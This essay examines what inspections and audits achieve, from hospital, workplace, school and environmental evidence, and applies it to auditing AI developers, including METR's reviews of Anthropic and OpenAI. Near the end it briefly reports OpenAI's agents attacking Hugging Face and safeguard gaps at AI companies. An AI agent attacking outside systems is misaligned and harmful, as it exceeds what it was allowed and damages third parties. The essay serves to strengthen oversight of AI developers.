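Barnett, Olenski and Jena tested whether inspections change care by comparing patients admitted to hospitals during inspections with those admitted in the three weeks before or after. The Joint Commission, the largest American accrediting body, carries out these inspections unannounced, so the two groups of patients should be similar. The study covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012 and found that patients admitted during inspection weeks were less likely to die within 30 days (summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, 2018).

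Each hospital is compared with itself, so the result probably isn't explained by better hospitals volunteering. It suggests that even hospitals in an accreditation scheme had room to improve, and that their staff took more care while inspectors were watching. It does not show that the inspectors' findings led to lasting fixes. If they had, patients in the weeks after the visit would have benefited too, and the comparison would have understated the effect. Evaluators who work inside an AI company for months might keep staff careful for longer, or staff might get used to them.

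### Why a result near zero is hard to interpret

A study may find little difference between inspected and uninspected organisations because inspection does nothing, because the organisations had little left to improve, or because the study measured something that inspection could hardly change.

When a measure has a maximum, organisations that already score near it have little room to improve. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011), a study mostly by Joint Commission staff, tracked how many hospitals exceeded 90% on each of 16 measures of care for common diseases. A hospital that already gives the right treatment to 95% of its patients can improve by at most 5 percentage points, however good its inspectors are, while a hospital at 60% could improve by 40. If most hospitals were near 95%, the average improvement would hide a large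 effect at the weaker ones.

Deaths have no such ceiling, but they depend heavily on how ill the patients are. If lapses in care caused 5% of the deaths among medical patients in the state-inspected group, and accreditation prevented a tenth of those, the death rate would fall from 10.6% to 10.55%. That would save about one life per 1,900 patients, but small differences in how ill the patients are could easily hide the benefit. In *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, Pellegrini (2019) objects to Lam and colleagues' study on similar grounds, arguing that researchers should judge accreditation by the outcomes it is designed to improve.

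He has a point, but it can become an excuse. If supporters choose the measure after seeing the results, they can pick one that improved. If they choose measures too close to the standards, the results may show only that hospitals fill in the required forms. Researchers can guard against both problems by fixing the measures beforehand and including at least one that matters to patients whatever the standards say. They should also report results separately for organisations that started well and those that started badly. An effect only among those that started badly suggests that the others had little room to improve. The inspection probably does not work if even the organisations that started badly show no effect on a measure that better care is known to change, and the margin of error is narrow.

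### Good performers and AI developers

These studies suggest two ways the benefit of an inspection could shrink as organisations get safer. First, inspections may prevent a roughly constant share of the harm. OSHA's average inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years at workplaces with three to six times the national injury rate. If the same proportion held at a workplace of similar size with an average rate, an inspection would prevent between 0.4 and 0.8 serious injuries over five years, a benefit worth about $23,000 to $42,000. Second, the benefit may disappear once an organisation performs well enough to satisfy whoever can penalise it. Gujarat's cleaner factories fit this pattern, because honest readings brought them little risk of a penalty.

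Which pattern applies to AI will depend on what the auditor does. An auditor who searches for unknown faults can prevent some harm at any developer that has them, but checking compliance with a standard the developer already meets will change very little. Under the constant-share pattern, a 9% reduction like OSHA's would lower the imagined developer's rate from 0.2 serious incidents a year to 0.182. The audit would prevent 0.018 incidents a year, or about one every 56 years, instead of the 0.048 assumed so far. An audit costing $5 million a year would pay for itself only if the average serious incident did at least about $280 million of damage.

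The assumed 24% reduction is therefore optimistic by the standards of workplace inspections. An AI audit could do better, since a team that spends months inside a company should find more than an inspector on a $3,400 visit. It could also do worse, because evaluators of frontier AI are still working out what to look for, while safety inspectors look for hazards that their rules already describe and pollution auditors measure against legal limits. OSHA can also fine an employer and Gujarat's regulator can cut off a factory's electricity, but embedded evaluators have no such powers.

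Confirming an effect as small as 9% at developers like the imagined one would take more than 9,000 organisation-years of data in each group. The OSHA researchers had injury records for more than 13,000 cases, at workplaces with nearly five serious injuries a year each. Even so, their main result only just reached statistical significance.

A low-risk rating is also much harder to support with evidence for an AI developer than for a factory. A typical workplace in the OSHA trial had about 23 serious injuries in five years, so halving the danger would probably show in its record. The imagined developer would have an expected total of one serious incident over the same period, too few for its record to reveal much about its risk. These trials also don't show what happens when a regulator stops inspecting organisations that it rates highly, as England did with its best schools.

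In the targeting study, inspections prevented the most injuries where the expected number was highest, and that number depends on size as well as carelessness. An auditor may therefore have more harm to prevent at a careful developer whose models run in thousands of companies than at a careless one whose model few people use.

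## What happened when top-rated organisations were inspected less?

England stopped routine inspections of its top-rated schools in 2012 and restarted them in 2021. In the United States, the workplace safety regulator (OSHA) and the Environmental Protection Agency have also promised good performers fewer inspections. Neither government designed these schemes as experiments, and their results are easy to misread.

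### England's exempt schools

Until September 2024, Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, graded each school overall as outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. In 2012 the Department for Education exempted outstanding primary and secondary schools from routine inspection to reduce the burden on them and give them more freedom (Ofsted, *A return to inspection*, 2022). Ofsted still assessed their risk using exam results, staffing data, complaints and other information. It could inspect a school if the assessment raised concerns or if the school changed significantly, for example by taking on another age group.

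The number of schools that had gone a decade without inspection grew quickly. The National Audit Office's *Ofsted's inspection of schools* (2018) counted 296 in August 2017. The government replied in the Department for Education's *NAO report on Ofsted* (2018) that Ofsted's inspections focused on the schools that most needed to improve. By November 2020, when the exemption ended, about 1,460 of the 3,400 exempt schools (43%) had gone at least ten years without a graded inspection.

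Of the 3,900 schools that were outstanding in 2012, about 1,900 had lost the grade by 2020 despite the exemption, usually after a risk assessment had led to an inspection. Another 570 kept the grade after an inspection, and 1,400 kept it because they were not inspected.

Ofsted resumed routine inspections in September 2021, after a pause for the pandemic. Over the next year it carried out graded inspections at 371 formerly exempt schools. On average, their last graded inspection had been more than 13 years earlier. Only 17% kept the outstanding grade, while 62% became good and 21% (about 78 schools) fell lower. Ofsted's repeated risk assessments had not triggered a visit to any of the schools that fell below good.

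Amanda Spielman, then the chief inspector, said the results showed that "removing a school from scrutiny does not make it better", according to Tes' *Ofsted* (2022). The stronger claim, that regular inspection would have kept these schools outstanding, requires that the old grades were out of date, that the schools had got worse, and that the lack of inspection was the reason.

### Whether the old grades were out of date

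The old grades were clearly an outdated guide to what an inspector would find. Many of the schools had changed a great deal in 13 years. Only 2% of the schools that were outstanding in 2012 had been academies (state schools outside local authority control) when Ofsted last inspected them. By 2020, 45% of outstanding schools were academies. Many schools will also have had a new headteacher.

Ofsted's risk assessments did little to show which schools still deserved their grades. Tes' *Ofsted reveals how its star exemptions fell from grace* reports that, early in the exemption, a senior Ofsted official called the process "robust" and noted that 40% of the 163 outstanding schools inspected in one year had declined. But that figure is little evidence that the process worked without knowing what share of the outstanding schools Ofsted did not inspect had also declined.

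Ofsted's *State-funded schools inspections and outcomes as at 31 August 2019* (2019) reports that 16% of the 392 exempt schools inspected in 2018/19 kept their top grade, and that Ofsted had chosen most of them because it was concerned about them. Ofsted had no such concern about the 371 schools inspected in 2021/22, yet only 17% of them kept the grade. If Ofsted's warning signs had been reliable, the schools without them should have done much better. The comparison is rough because Ofsted introduced new standards and the pandemic disrupted schools between the two years.

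### Whether the schools had got worse

A lower grade does not prove that a school got worse, because Ofsted had changed its standards. About 82% of the exempt schools had not had a graded inspection under either of the two most recent sets. The newer set, introduced in 2019, put more emphasis on the curriculum and made outstanding harder to achieve. After it took effect, the share of outstanding special schools, nurseries and pupil referral units that kept the grade fell from 93% to 84% in a year, even though these schools had never been exempt, according to Ofsted's *State-funded schools inspections and outcomes as at 31 August 2020* (2020).

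Some schools would also have lost their grade through regression to the mean. Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 schools deserve to be rated outstanding. Inspectors correctly give that grade to 80% of them and mistakenly give it to 9% of the other 8,500, so 1,200 + 765 = 1,965 schools are rated outstanding. If the schools and the error rates stay the same, and inspectors make fresh mistakes at the next visit, (0.8 × 1,200) + (0.09 × 765) = 1,029 of these schools will keep the grade and almost half will lose it without having got worse.

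*School inspection in England*, Hutchinson's 2016 report for the Education Policy Institute, checked whether falling grades matched falling results, measured by pupils' progress between a school's last two inspections from 2005 to 2015. Among outstanding primary schools where progress had not fallen substantially, 64% lost the grade. Where progress had fallen sharply and stayed down, 65% lost it after a gradual fall and 67% after a sudden one. Only 64 schools had such a fall, but losing the grade was evidently a poor guide to whether pupils were learning less.

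The results also changed a good deal from year to year.

| Year | Schools | Kept outstanding | Became good | Fell below good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | 392 exempt | 16% | 56% | 28% |
| 2019/20 | 253 exempt | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| 2021/22 | 371 formerly exempt | 17% | 62% | 21% |
| 2022/23 | About 540 formerly exempt | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| 2023/24 | 1,214 outstanding, nearly all formerly exempt | 39% | 55% | 6% |

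The last two rows come from Ofsted's *Main findings* (2023) and *Main findings* (2024). Ofsted first visited the schools that had gone longest without inspection, so the improvement may have come from later inspections reaching schools with more recent grades. The secondary schools inspected in 2021/22 do not fit this explanation. FFT Education Datalab, a research group that analyses English school data, found that about half of them had gone 14 years or more without inspection, and 35% of these kept the grade. Since 26 of all 104 kept it, the rate among the others must have been only about 15%. The schools that had gone longest without inspection had passed the most risk assessments, which may have filtered out weaker schools.

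Grades also improved among schools that had never been exempt. The share of schools previously graded good that kept or raised their grade at a graded inspection rose from 61% in 2021/22 to 78% in 2023/24. Whittaker, in *More 'outstanding' schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?*, reports that Ofsted saw "no clear reason" for the rise among outstanding schools, though it thought events it had held to explain the standards might have helped. Others suggested that inspectors had become reluctant to downgrade schools after a coroner ruled that an inspection had contributed to the death of a headteacher, Ruth Perry. Schools had also had more time to recover from the pandemic. Because the share of outstanding schools keeping their grade more than doubled in two years, the 2021/22 figure cannot be a reliable measure of how far schools had declined over 13 years.

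Some schools probably did get worse. A higher bar for outstanding explains a drop to good more easily than a drop below good. Of the formerly exempt primary schools inspected in 2021/22, 21% fell below good, compared with 10% of all primary schools at their most recent inspection. For secondary schools, the figures were almost the same for both groups, at 21% of those formerly exempt and 20% of all schools. Ofsted warns that these are not like-for-like comparisons.

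The new grades also reflected real differences between schools. Inspectors in 2021/22 had no recent exam results because exams were cancelled during the pandemic. When the 2022 results came out, 22 of the 26 secondary schools that had stayed outstanding had a Progress 8 score of at least 0.5, meaning their pupils did at least half a grade better per subject, on average, than pupils elsewhere with similar earlier results. However, one year's results cannot show whether a school had improved or declined.

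Safeguarding, meaning a school's arrangements for keeping pupils safe from harm, held up much better than the grades. Inspectors found it effective at 97% of the 371 schools, or all but about 11. The following year, they found it ineffective at 64 (1.7%) of the 3,722 schools of all kinds that had a graded inspection. A count of lost grades would therefore greatly exaggerate any increase in danger to pupils. Similarly, an AI developer could lose a top rating because its documentation had got worse, even though its protection against serious incidents was as good as before.

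### Whether the lack of inspection was to blame

To find out whether the exemption made schools worse, researchers would need to compare exempt schools with similar schools that Ofsted continued to inspect. Ofsted has published no such comparison, and the exemption covered every outstanding primary and secondary school, so there was no obvious group to compare them with.

Special schools, nurseries and pupil referral units are the closest available comparison for the exempt schools. Of those inspected in 2019/20, 84% of the outstanding ones kept their grade, compared with 15% of exempt schools. The gap is mostly uninformative, because Ofsted had picked many of the exempt schools for inspection over concerns about them, while many of the other institutions had short visits that could not change a grade.

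The ungraded inspections of 2023/24 allow a fairer comparison. Inspectors visited outstanding schools and judged whether the grade still seemed right. They had doubts at 38% of formerly exempt schools and 26% of never-exempt ones. With about 180 schools in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 22 percentage points. The exemption may have caused some of that difference, but so may other differences between the kinds of school in each group, such as ordinary secondary schools and nurseries.

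Many of the schools would have lost their outstanding grade even under regular inspection. In Hutchinson's data, about two-thirds of outstanding primary schools lost it at their next inspection, although some of those inspections came after 2012 and followed concerns. Among formerly exempt primaries inspected in 2021/22, 86% lost it. The gap of about 20 percentage points is a better starting point than the full 86% for estimating how many schools, if any, regular inspection would have kept outstanding, and tougher standards could explain much of that gap.

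Inspections can improve schools. Allen and Burgess compared English schools that only just failed an inspection with schools that only just passed, and found that the failing schools' exam scores improved over the next two to three years. But their study covers schools near the bottom of the ratings, where failing creates pressure to change. Confirming an outstanding grade creates no such pressure, though removing it might.

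### Two American programmes for good performers

OSHA has run the Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982. To reach the highest level, called Star, a worksite needs a good safety system and injury rates below its industry's average, and OSHA assessors visit before admitting it. OSHA then removes the site from its lists for planned inspections, but still investigates deaths and complaints there and re-evaluates the site every three to five years.

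The Government Accountability Office recommended in 2004 that OSHA evaluate its voluntary programmes before expanding them. In 2009, it reported that the Voluntary Protection Programs had kept growing while OSHA still had no adequate assessment of their effect. OSHA had commissioned a study, but the Office considered it too flawed to rely on. The Office also found that some sites had remained members after fatal accidents, and that some member sites had injury rates above their industry's average.

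OSHA generally agreed with the recommendations. It has also defended the programmes by pointing out that members' injury rates average about half those of their industries. But sites need low rates to get in, so the average would be low even if membership had no effect, or if members became slightly less safe after OSHA stopped its planned inspections.

The Environmental Protection Agency ran a similar programme, Performance Track, from 2000 to 2009. To join, facilities had to have a good record of obeying environmental law and an environmental management system, and promise improvements beyond what the law required. Members got public recognition and were a low priority for routine inspections. The agency described them as top environmental performers and credited them with large savings in water, energy and waste. Those totals relied on members' own reports and did not show how much the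 same facilities would have saved outside the programme.

In *Performance Track's Postmortem* (2014), Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash used case studies and a large survey to compare Performance Track members with similar facilities. They could not confirm that members had better environmental performance. Members stood out mainly for their readiness to engage with government and community groups. A regulator that rewards good performers with fewer inspections may therefore be rewarding organisations for being good at dealing with regulators. An AI developer that publishes long safety reports and invites evaluators in could benefit in the same way.

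### How long a rating stays informative

Parents choosing a secondary school often rely on old inspections. In *How useful are Ofsted inspection judgements for informing secondary school choice?*, Bokhove, Jerrim and Sims (2023) tested whether the grades available to parents predicted how well schools would do once their children were there. An outstanding grade predicted better exam results, but only if the inspection was within the previous five years. Later results were almost the same for schools graded good, requires improvement and inadequate.

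FFT Education Datalab's *Are Ofsted inspections helpful for choosing secondary schools* (2023) summarises research on parents choosing among 2,538 schools in 2013. By the time their children started, the latest inspection was 1,040 days old on average, and half the schools had a different headteacher. After the researchers allowed for pupils' backgrounds and the exam results parents could already see, an outstanding grade predicted results only 0.1 standard deviations higher. The link between grades and pupils' progress was stronger for inspections less than two years old.

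The results of 2021/22 allow a rough estimate of how fast the grades themselves aged. If a fraction *s* of schools would keep the grade at an immediate second inspection, and a fraction *p* of the remaining schools lose it each year, then

*share that keeps the grade after t years = s × (1 − p)^t*

If inspectors never made mistakes, *s* would be 1, and *p* would have to be about 13% a year for 17% of the schools to keep the grade after 13 years. Half would lose it within about five years. With the mistakes in the earlier example, *s* is 0.52, *p* is about 8%, and half of the well-founded grades would still hold after about eight years. Tougher standards account for some of the losses, so the schools may have changed more slowly than either estimate implies. On the other hand, these schools had passed every risk assessment, so outstanding schools as a whole may have changed faster.

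Ratings of AI developers probably go out of date faster, because a developer may replace its main product several times a year. Suppose the imagined developer has 15.2 hidden faults after its audit, and each major release adds two. After three releases it has 21.2, more than the 20 it had before the audit. The repairs still help, since there would be 26 faults without them, but an insurer who relied on the old report would be covering a more dangerous company than the report describes. Such a rating should expire after a set number of major changes as well as after a set time.

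### What withdrawing oversight can reveal

Adding an audit shows what one more check achieves, but not how much of an organisation's good conduct depends on the checks it already has. The landlord whose boiler engineer comes every autumn could add a spring visit and see no difference, because the autumn visit already prevents most leaks. If she owned many flats, she could measure the autumn visit's effect by skipping it in some. Withdrawing inspections can also reveal whether they deter bad conduct, because that effect should fade once staff no longer expect an inspector.

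Researchers running such a test should choose at random which organisations lose oversight, then measure both groups in the same way at the end. In 2012, England could have exempted a randomly chosen half of its 3,900 outstanding schools from inspection. Years later, inspectors could have visited 400 schools from each half, applying the same standards without knowing which schools had been exempt. If about half the schools kept the grade, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between the groups. At the National Audit Office's estimate of £7,200 per inspection, the 800 visits would have cost about £5.8 million, compared with the £44 million Ofsted spent on inspecting state schools in 2017/18. OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency could also have chosen at random which qualifying sites received fewer inspections.

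Withdrawing inspections shows what they add only if the withdrawal lasts long enough for habits to fade and staff believe that the inspectors will stay away. The exempt schools knew that Ofsted could still visit, and parents could still see their exam results, so even a fair comparison would have measured only the effect of routine visits. People could also get hurt if oversight turned out to matter. That risk is easier to accept at a school where someone still monitors exam results and safeguarding than at an AI developer whose worst incident could be a catastrophe.

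A study of AI developers would also record too few incidents to learn much. Removing any prospect of an audit raises the imagined developer's rate from 0.2 to 0.25 serious incidents a year, and detecting that difference would take about 1,400 organisation-years in each group. Searching both groups for hidden faults at the end would be far more efficient. If the searchers found 30% of the faults, they would find an average of 7.5 at each developer without audits and 6 at each of the others. If the number found at each developer followed a Poisson distribution, about 47 developers per group would be enough, but far fewer than that build frontier models.

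## How much of an audit's effect can be read from its findings?

A long list of findings doesn't prove that an audit was worthwhile, because a finding prevents harm only under certain conditions. An audit can also prevent harm without producing any findings. Readers may still rely on findings to judge audits of AI developers, because there are too few developers, with too few serious incidents, for trials like those in factories.

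### From a finding to a prevented incident

A finding counts fully towards an audit's added effect only if it meets five conditions:

- The organisation did not already know of the fault.
- The fault could have caused a serious incident.
- The organisation repaired it.
- Somebody checked that the repair works.
- The organisation was unlikely to have found the fault soon anyway.

Suppose the auditor of the imagined developer reports 10 faults, and the developer already knew of 4. The other 6 are new, the same number as in the earlier calculation. In that calculation, every hidden fault had a 1% chance per year of causing a serious incident. Suppose instead that half of the faults are harmless and the other half each have a 2% chance, so the average is still 1%.

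| Condition | Assumption | Findings that remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | The auditor reports 10 faults | 10 |
| New | The developer already knew of 4 | 6 |
| Serious | Half could cause a serious incident | 3 |
| Repaired | The developer reports fixing 80% | 2.4 |
| Repair works | A quarter of the repairs fail a check | 1.8 |
| Not found soon anyway | Staff would have found a third within weeks | 1.2 |

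The last 1.2 faults would have caused 1.2 × 0.02 = 0.024 serious incidents a year. This is half the 0.048 that the audit seemed to prevent, because the earlier calculation assumed that every repair works and that the faults would have stayed hidden all year without the audit.

How soon the organisation would have found a fault without the auditor is the hardest thing to judge, and it can change the value of a repair many times over. Repairing a fault that has a 2% chance of causing an incident each year avoids an expected 0.06 incidents if the fault would have lasted three years, but less than 0.002 if staff would have fixed it within a month. An auditor who had found Anthropic's three test breaches on 20 July 2026 would have been only a few days ahead of the company, but about three months ahead if she had found the earliest one when it happened in April. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133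 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one of Anthropic's safeguards did not cover certain traffic for about eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026.

A developer can use its records of how long its staff took to find earlier faults to estimate how long they would have taken to find the faults an auditor found. This estimate will usually be too low, because the records leave out faults that nobody has found yet.

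### A sealed list of known problems

After an audit, people disagree about what they knew before it. An engineer may say everyone knew about a fault that nobody had written down, while the manager who invited the auditor may want to call an old problem a discovery. The developer can settle most of these disputes by listing every known fault before the audit and giving the list to someone outside the company. The auditor sees the list only after her own findings are final. A neutral person then compares it with the findings, and any finding not on the list counts as new.

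The entries have to be specific, because "Monitoring may have gaps" would match almost any problem an auditor could find in a monitoring system. A useful entry gives the system, what goes wrong, when staff found it, who is responsible for the repair and when they plan to finish it.

A company that does not want to hand over such a sensitive document can instead publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short string that a standard program computes from a file. Even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different string. When the company opens the list after the audit, anyone allowed to see it can recompute the hash and confirm that the list is unchanged. Before hashing the file, the company should add some random text to it so that outsiders cannot test guesses about its entries against the hash.

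A hash proves that the list has not changed, but not that the developer compiled it honestly. A developer that resents the audit could pad its list with suspicions, and one that wants credit for admitting auditors could omit some known faults. The neutral person should therefore check a sample of entries and findings against the developer's dated bug records.

An auditor can also help by reporting a fault that is already on the list of known faults. Suppose staff have known for a year about a fault that has a 2% chance of causing an incident each year, and have no plans to fix it. If her report leads them to fix it a year earlier than they otherwise would have, it prevents 0.02 expected incidents, the same as repairing a new fault with the same risk that would have lasted another year. Evaluators can use the planned repair dates on the list to estimate this benefit separately.

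### Estimating how many faults nobody has found

The sealed list also makes capture-recapture possible, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see what share of it is marked. Here, the developer's list is the first catch and the auditor's findings are the second.

The imagined developer knows of 12 faults. The auditor finds 10, and 4 of them are on the list. She has therefore found a third of the known faults. If she was equally good at finding the others, her 10 findings are a third of all the faults, so there are 30:

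*estimated total = faults on the list × faults the auditor found ÷ faults that both found = 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30*

The list and the audit report together contain 12 + 6 = 18 different faults, which leaves an estimated 12 that nobody has found. In this example the developer has 32 faults, 12 known to it and 20 hidden, so the estimate is close to the true number of unfound faults, 32 − 18 = 14.

Chance can change the estimate a lot when the numbers are this small. If the auditor's 10 findings had included 3 known faults, the estimate would be 40, and with 5 it would be 24. A version of the formula for small samples gives (13 × 11 ÷ 5) − 1, or about 28, with a 95% confidence interval that extends up to about 41. The bottom of the range is the 18 faults already found, so the figures are compatible with anything from no unfound faults to more than 20.

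The method also assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that a fault on the developer's list is no easier for the auditor to find than any other. Shared blind spots break this assumption and make the estimate too low. If there were another 30 faults in a system that neither the developer's staff nor the auditor examined, the counts would still be 12, 10 and 4, and the estimate would stay at 30 when the true total was 62.

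Using the developer's methods has a similar effect. An auditor who mostly reran the developer's own tests might find 8 of the 12 known faults and only 2 new ones. The estimated total would then be 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15, leaving one fault to find. The more the auditor repeated the developer's tests, the less the audit would add and the fewer faults would seem to remain.

The estimate can also be too high. If the auditor has seen the list and avoids repeating what is on it, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. The same happens if the developer repairs some of the listed faults before she arrives, because she can no longer find them. The comparison should therefore include only faults that were still present during the audit. Someone also has to decide when two differently worded descriptions refer to the same fault.

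Publishing a figure such as "12 faults remain" as a measure of safety would be risky. The estimate is more useful as a warning. If it is much higher than the number of faults already seen, both searches have probably missed a lot. A low estimate is reassuring only if the auditor used different methods and looked in different places.

### METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report

METR has published the original and updated versions of one of its reviews, so readers can trace individual findings through to a company's text. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Most of Anthropic's tests of how well models work on their own had become too easy to show much, so its case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's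 most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that five of the 16 at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

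METR started its formal review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on 25 March and finished two versions of the review on 27 April. The original version covers Anthropic's report as it stood that day. The updated version covers the text METR expected after Anthropic's revisions, and leaves out two of the nine issues.

| METR's objection | Severity | In the updated review |
|---|---|---|
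| Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a negative one | Significant | Removed |
| Anthropic left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements | Minor | Removed |
| Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant | Remains |
| The lowest answer on offer covered every chance from 0% to 50% | Significant | Remains |
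| Employees may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant | Remains |
| AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it | Significant | Remains |
| Employees may have felt pressure to imply less risk in the follow-up conversations | Minor | Remains |
| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged answers that understated the model | Minor | Remains |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Remains |

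Anthropic could meet each of the two removed objections by editing a sentence, in one case to make clear that one employee had never directly answered and in the other to add "modest". Meeting most of the others would have required a better survey or a new argument. The seven remaining issues show that a company can respond to findings quickly while the weaknesses in its evidence remain. For example, even with the correct count, 15 employees had said only that the chance was below 50%. The remaining issues do not show that Anthropic rejected the criticism, because METR completed the updated review in anticipation of changes to the wording, and nobody could enlarge a finished survey.

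It is unclear how much of this was new to Anthropic. METR learnt about the missing answer from Anthropic, so someone there had the information, though perhaps nobody had noticed that it contradicted the report. METR had also received Anthropic's internal review of the report, which gave it more to work with but means that outsiders cannot tell which objections it would have reached independently. A list deposited beforehand would have answered both questions.

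None of the issues was "critical", METR's term for a problem severe enough to make it disagree significantly with the main conclusion. This was partly because of evidence from outside the report. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Without that evidence, METR would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have rated some issues as critical if the answers had not been good enough. How severely an auditor rates a fault can therefore depend on what it knows from elsewhere as well as on the fault itself.

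Both versions conclude that the risk was very low but that Anthropic's report did not contain enough evidence to establish this. The two expected corrections would not have made any model safer, though they could prevent harm if someone had been about to rely on the original sentence, for example to justify weaker safeguards. The advice for later surveys may matter more. METR recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%, and readers can check Anthropic's later reports for these changes. Readers also learnt that Anthropic's conclusion depended on evidence it had not presented, which is useful even if the company changes nothing.

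Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the entire review that METR released on 8 May 2026. Anthropic did not use the veto and made no redactions, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. If companies do use such vetoes, published reviews will be a biased sample, and the most damaging findings will be the most likely to be missing.

### Seventeen recommendations on gpt-oss

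METR also gave OpenAI advice that could change an experiment before a release (METR, 2025). OpenAI planned to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone could run and modify it. OpenAI first tested how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it to cause harm. METR reviewed the methods of those tests and made 17 recommendations, 6 of which it considered urgent.

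| Subject of the recommendation | Made | Implemented | Urgent ones made | Urgent ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing out the model's full abilities | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

These are METR's figures. OpenAI said it had adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations, which leaves 8 that it declined. The extra one may be the urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI listed both groups in an appendix to the model's documentation and gave METR its reasons for declining.

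OpenAI implemented 5 of the 6 urgent recommendations but only 3 of the other 11, so it gave priority to what METR considered most important. The overall adoption rate of 8 in 17 doesn't show this. The rate also depends on what reviewers are allowed to recommend. OpenAI had asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. If METR had been free to propose work that would take a year, the rate would probably have been lower, even if the advice had been better.

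One of METR's urgent recommendations was to run additional checks on ProtocolQA, a biology test. It was the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not beaten the expert benchmark, so an error in it could affect whether OpenAI classified a model as highly dangerous. An earlier version of the test had overstated the models' performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. The correction improved the measurement but made the models look less capable, so it may have prevented a false alarm rather than a dangerous release.

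METR could check most of the changes by reading the paper OpenAI published about the experiments. Outsiders have less evidence, because they cannot compare this paper with the draft METR reviewed. METR had originally mentioned differences between the two when discussing OpenAI's response to a request for clear danger thresholds. OpenAI asked METR to remove the passage because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR agreed, and said its conclusions had not changed. But comparing the text before and after a review provides some of the best evidence of what the review achieved. Even that comparison would not show which changes OpenAI had already planned, or which came from the other outside reviewers who saw the same draft.

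The partly addressed recommendation concerned thresholds. METR wanted to know which test results would lead OpenAI to classify a model as highly capable in a dangerous field. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not disclose what they were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them, so outsiders cannot check whether it kept to them. METR suggested that developers share their current thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them. Like a sealed list, this would prevent anyone from adjusting the standard after seeing the result.

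### Repairs that nobody outside has checked

A company's statement that it has fixed a fault is some evidence, but engineers can misunderstand a problem or fix only the example in the auditor's report. In Gujarat, engineering colleges repeated the auditors' pollution readings. An AI auditor could similarly repeat the original test after the repair, then try a variation the engineers have not seen. According to CNA, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

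Organisations can also lose track of fixes that everyone has agreed on. *Experience feedback committees* covers 206 corrective actions that committees in hospital departments chose after reviewing incidents. Only 26% of the actions had a deadline, and 22% had nobody in charge. The committees were not auditors, but an auditor's recommendation is just as easy to neglect if it has no deadline or nobody is responsible for it.

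An outside investigation may not cover repairs. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two METR employees and a Redwood employee working for METR spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They mostly examined the period from 7 to 13 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face* states that OpenAI's planned repairs and internal investigation were outside their scope.

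Goyal and colleagues describe further limits. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance, the investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR stated in the published report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can therefore have some confidence in the answers to the seven questions, but they cannot conclude from the report that a similar attack has become less likely, because that depends on the repairs.

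### Audits that came before accidents

Accident investigators often ask what an earlier audit should have found. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, analysed 44 reports on major accidents. They looked for statements about what audits could have done differently, and sorted the failures they found into nine types in four groups:

- Auditors misjudged how important a threat was.
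- Audits did not lead to timely action on known problems that were getting worse.
- People were confused about the purpose and scope of the audit.
- Auditors paid too little attention to critical hazards. Some concentrated on paperwork instead of operations, and some missed a threat while praising the organisation's performance.

The study cannot show how often audits fail, because it includes only organisations that had a major accident. Audits that prevented accidents never appear in accident reports. Investigators also write with hindsight, which makes warning signs look clearer.

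The failures still matter for anyone who judges audits by their findings. An audit that misses a grave threat and praises the organisation produces a short list of findings, just like a good audit of a safe organisation. An auditor who ignores a worsening problem because it is already on the sealed list could repeat one of the failures that investigators described. Whether a problem is new is a good test of what the auditor discovered, but she should not rely on it to decide which repairs to press for.

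### Why the number of findings misleads

If companies or regulators reward auditors for the number of their findings, auditors will look for faults that are easy to find, such as missing documents. *Preventing fatal accidents in construction through the management of barriers* describes a field test in which a client audited 12 activities at two construction projects, using checklists about protection against fatal accidents. The auditors checked 144 items and found 44 deviations, 40 of which were due to inadequate documentation.

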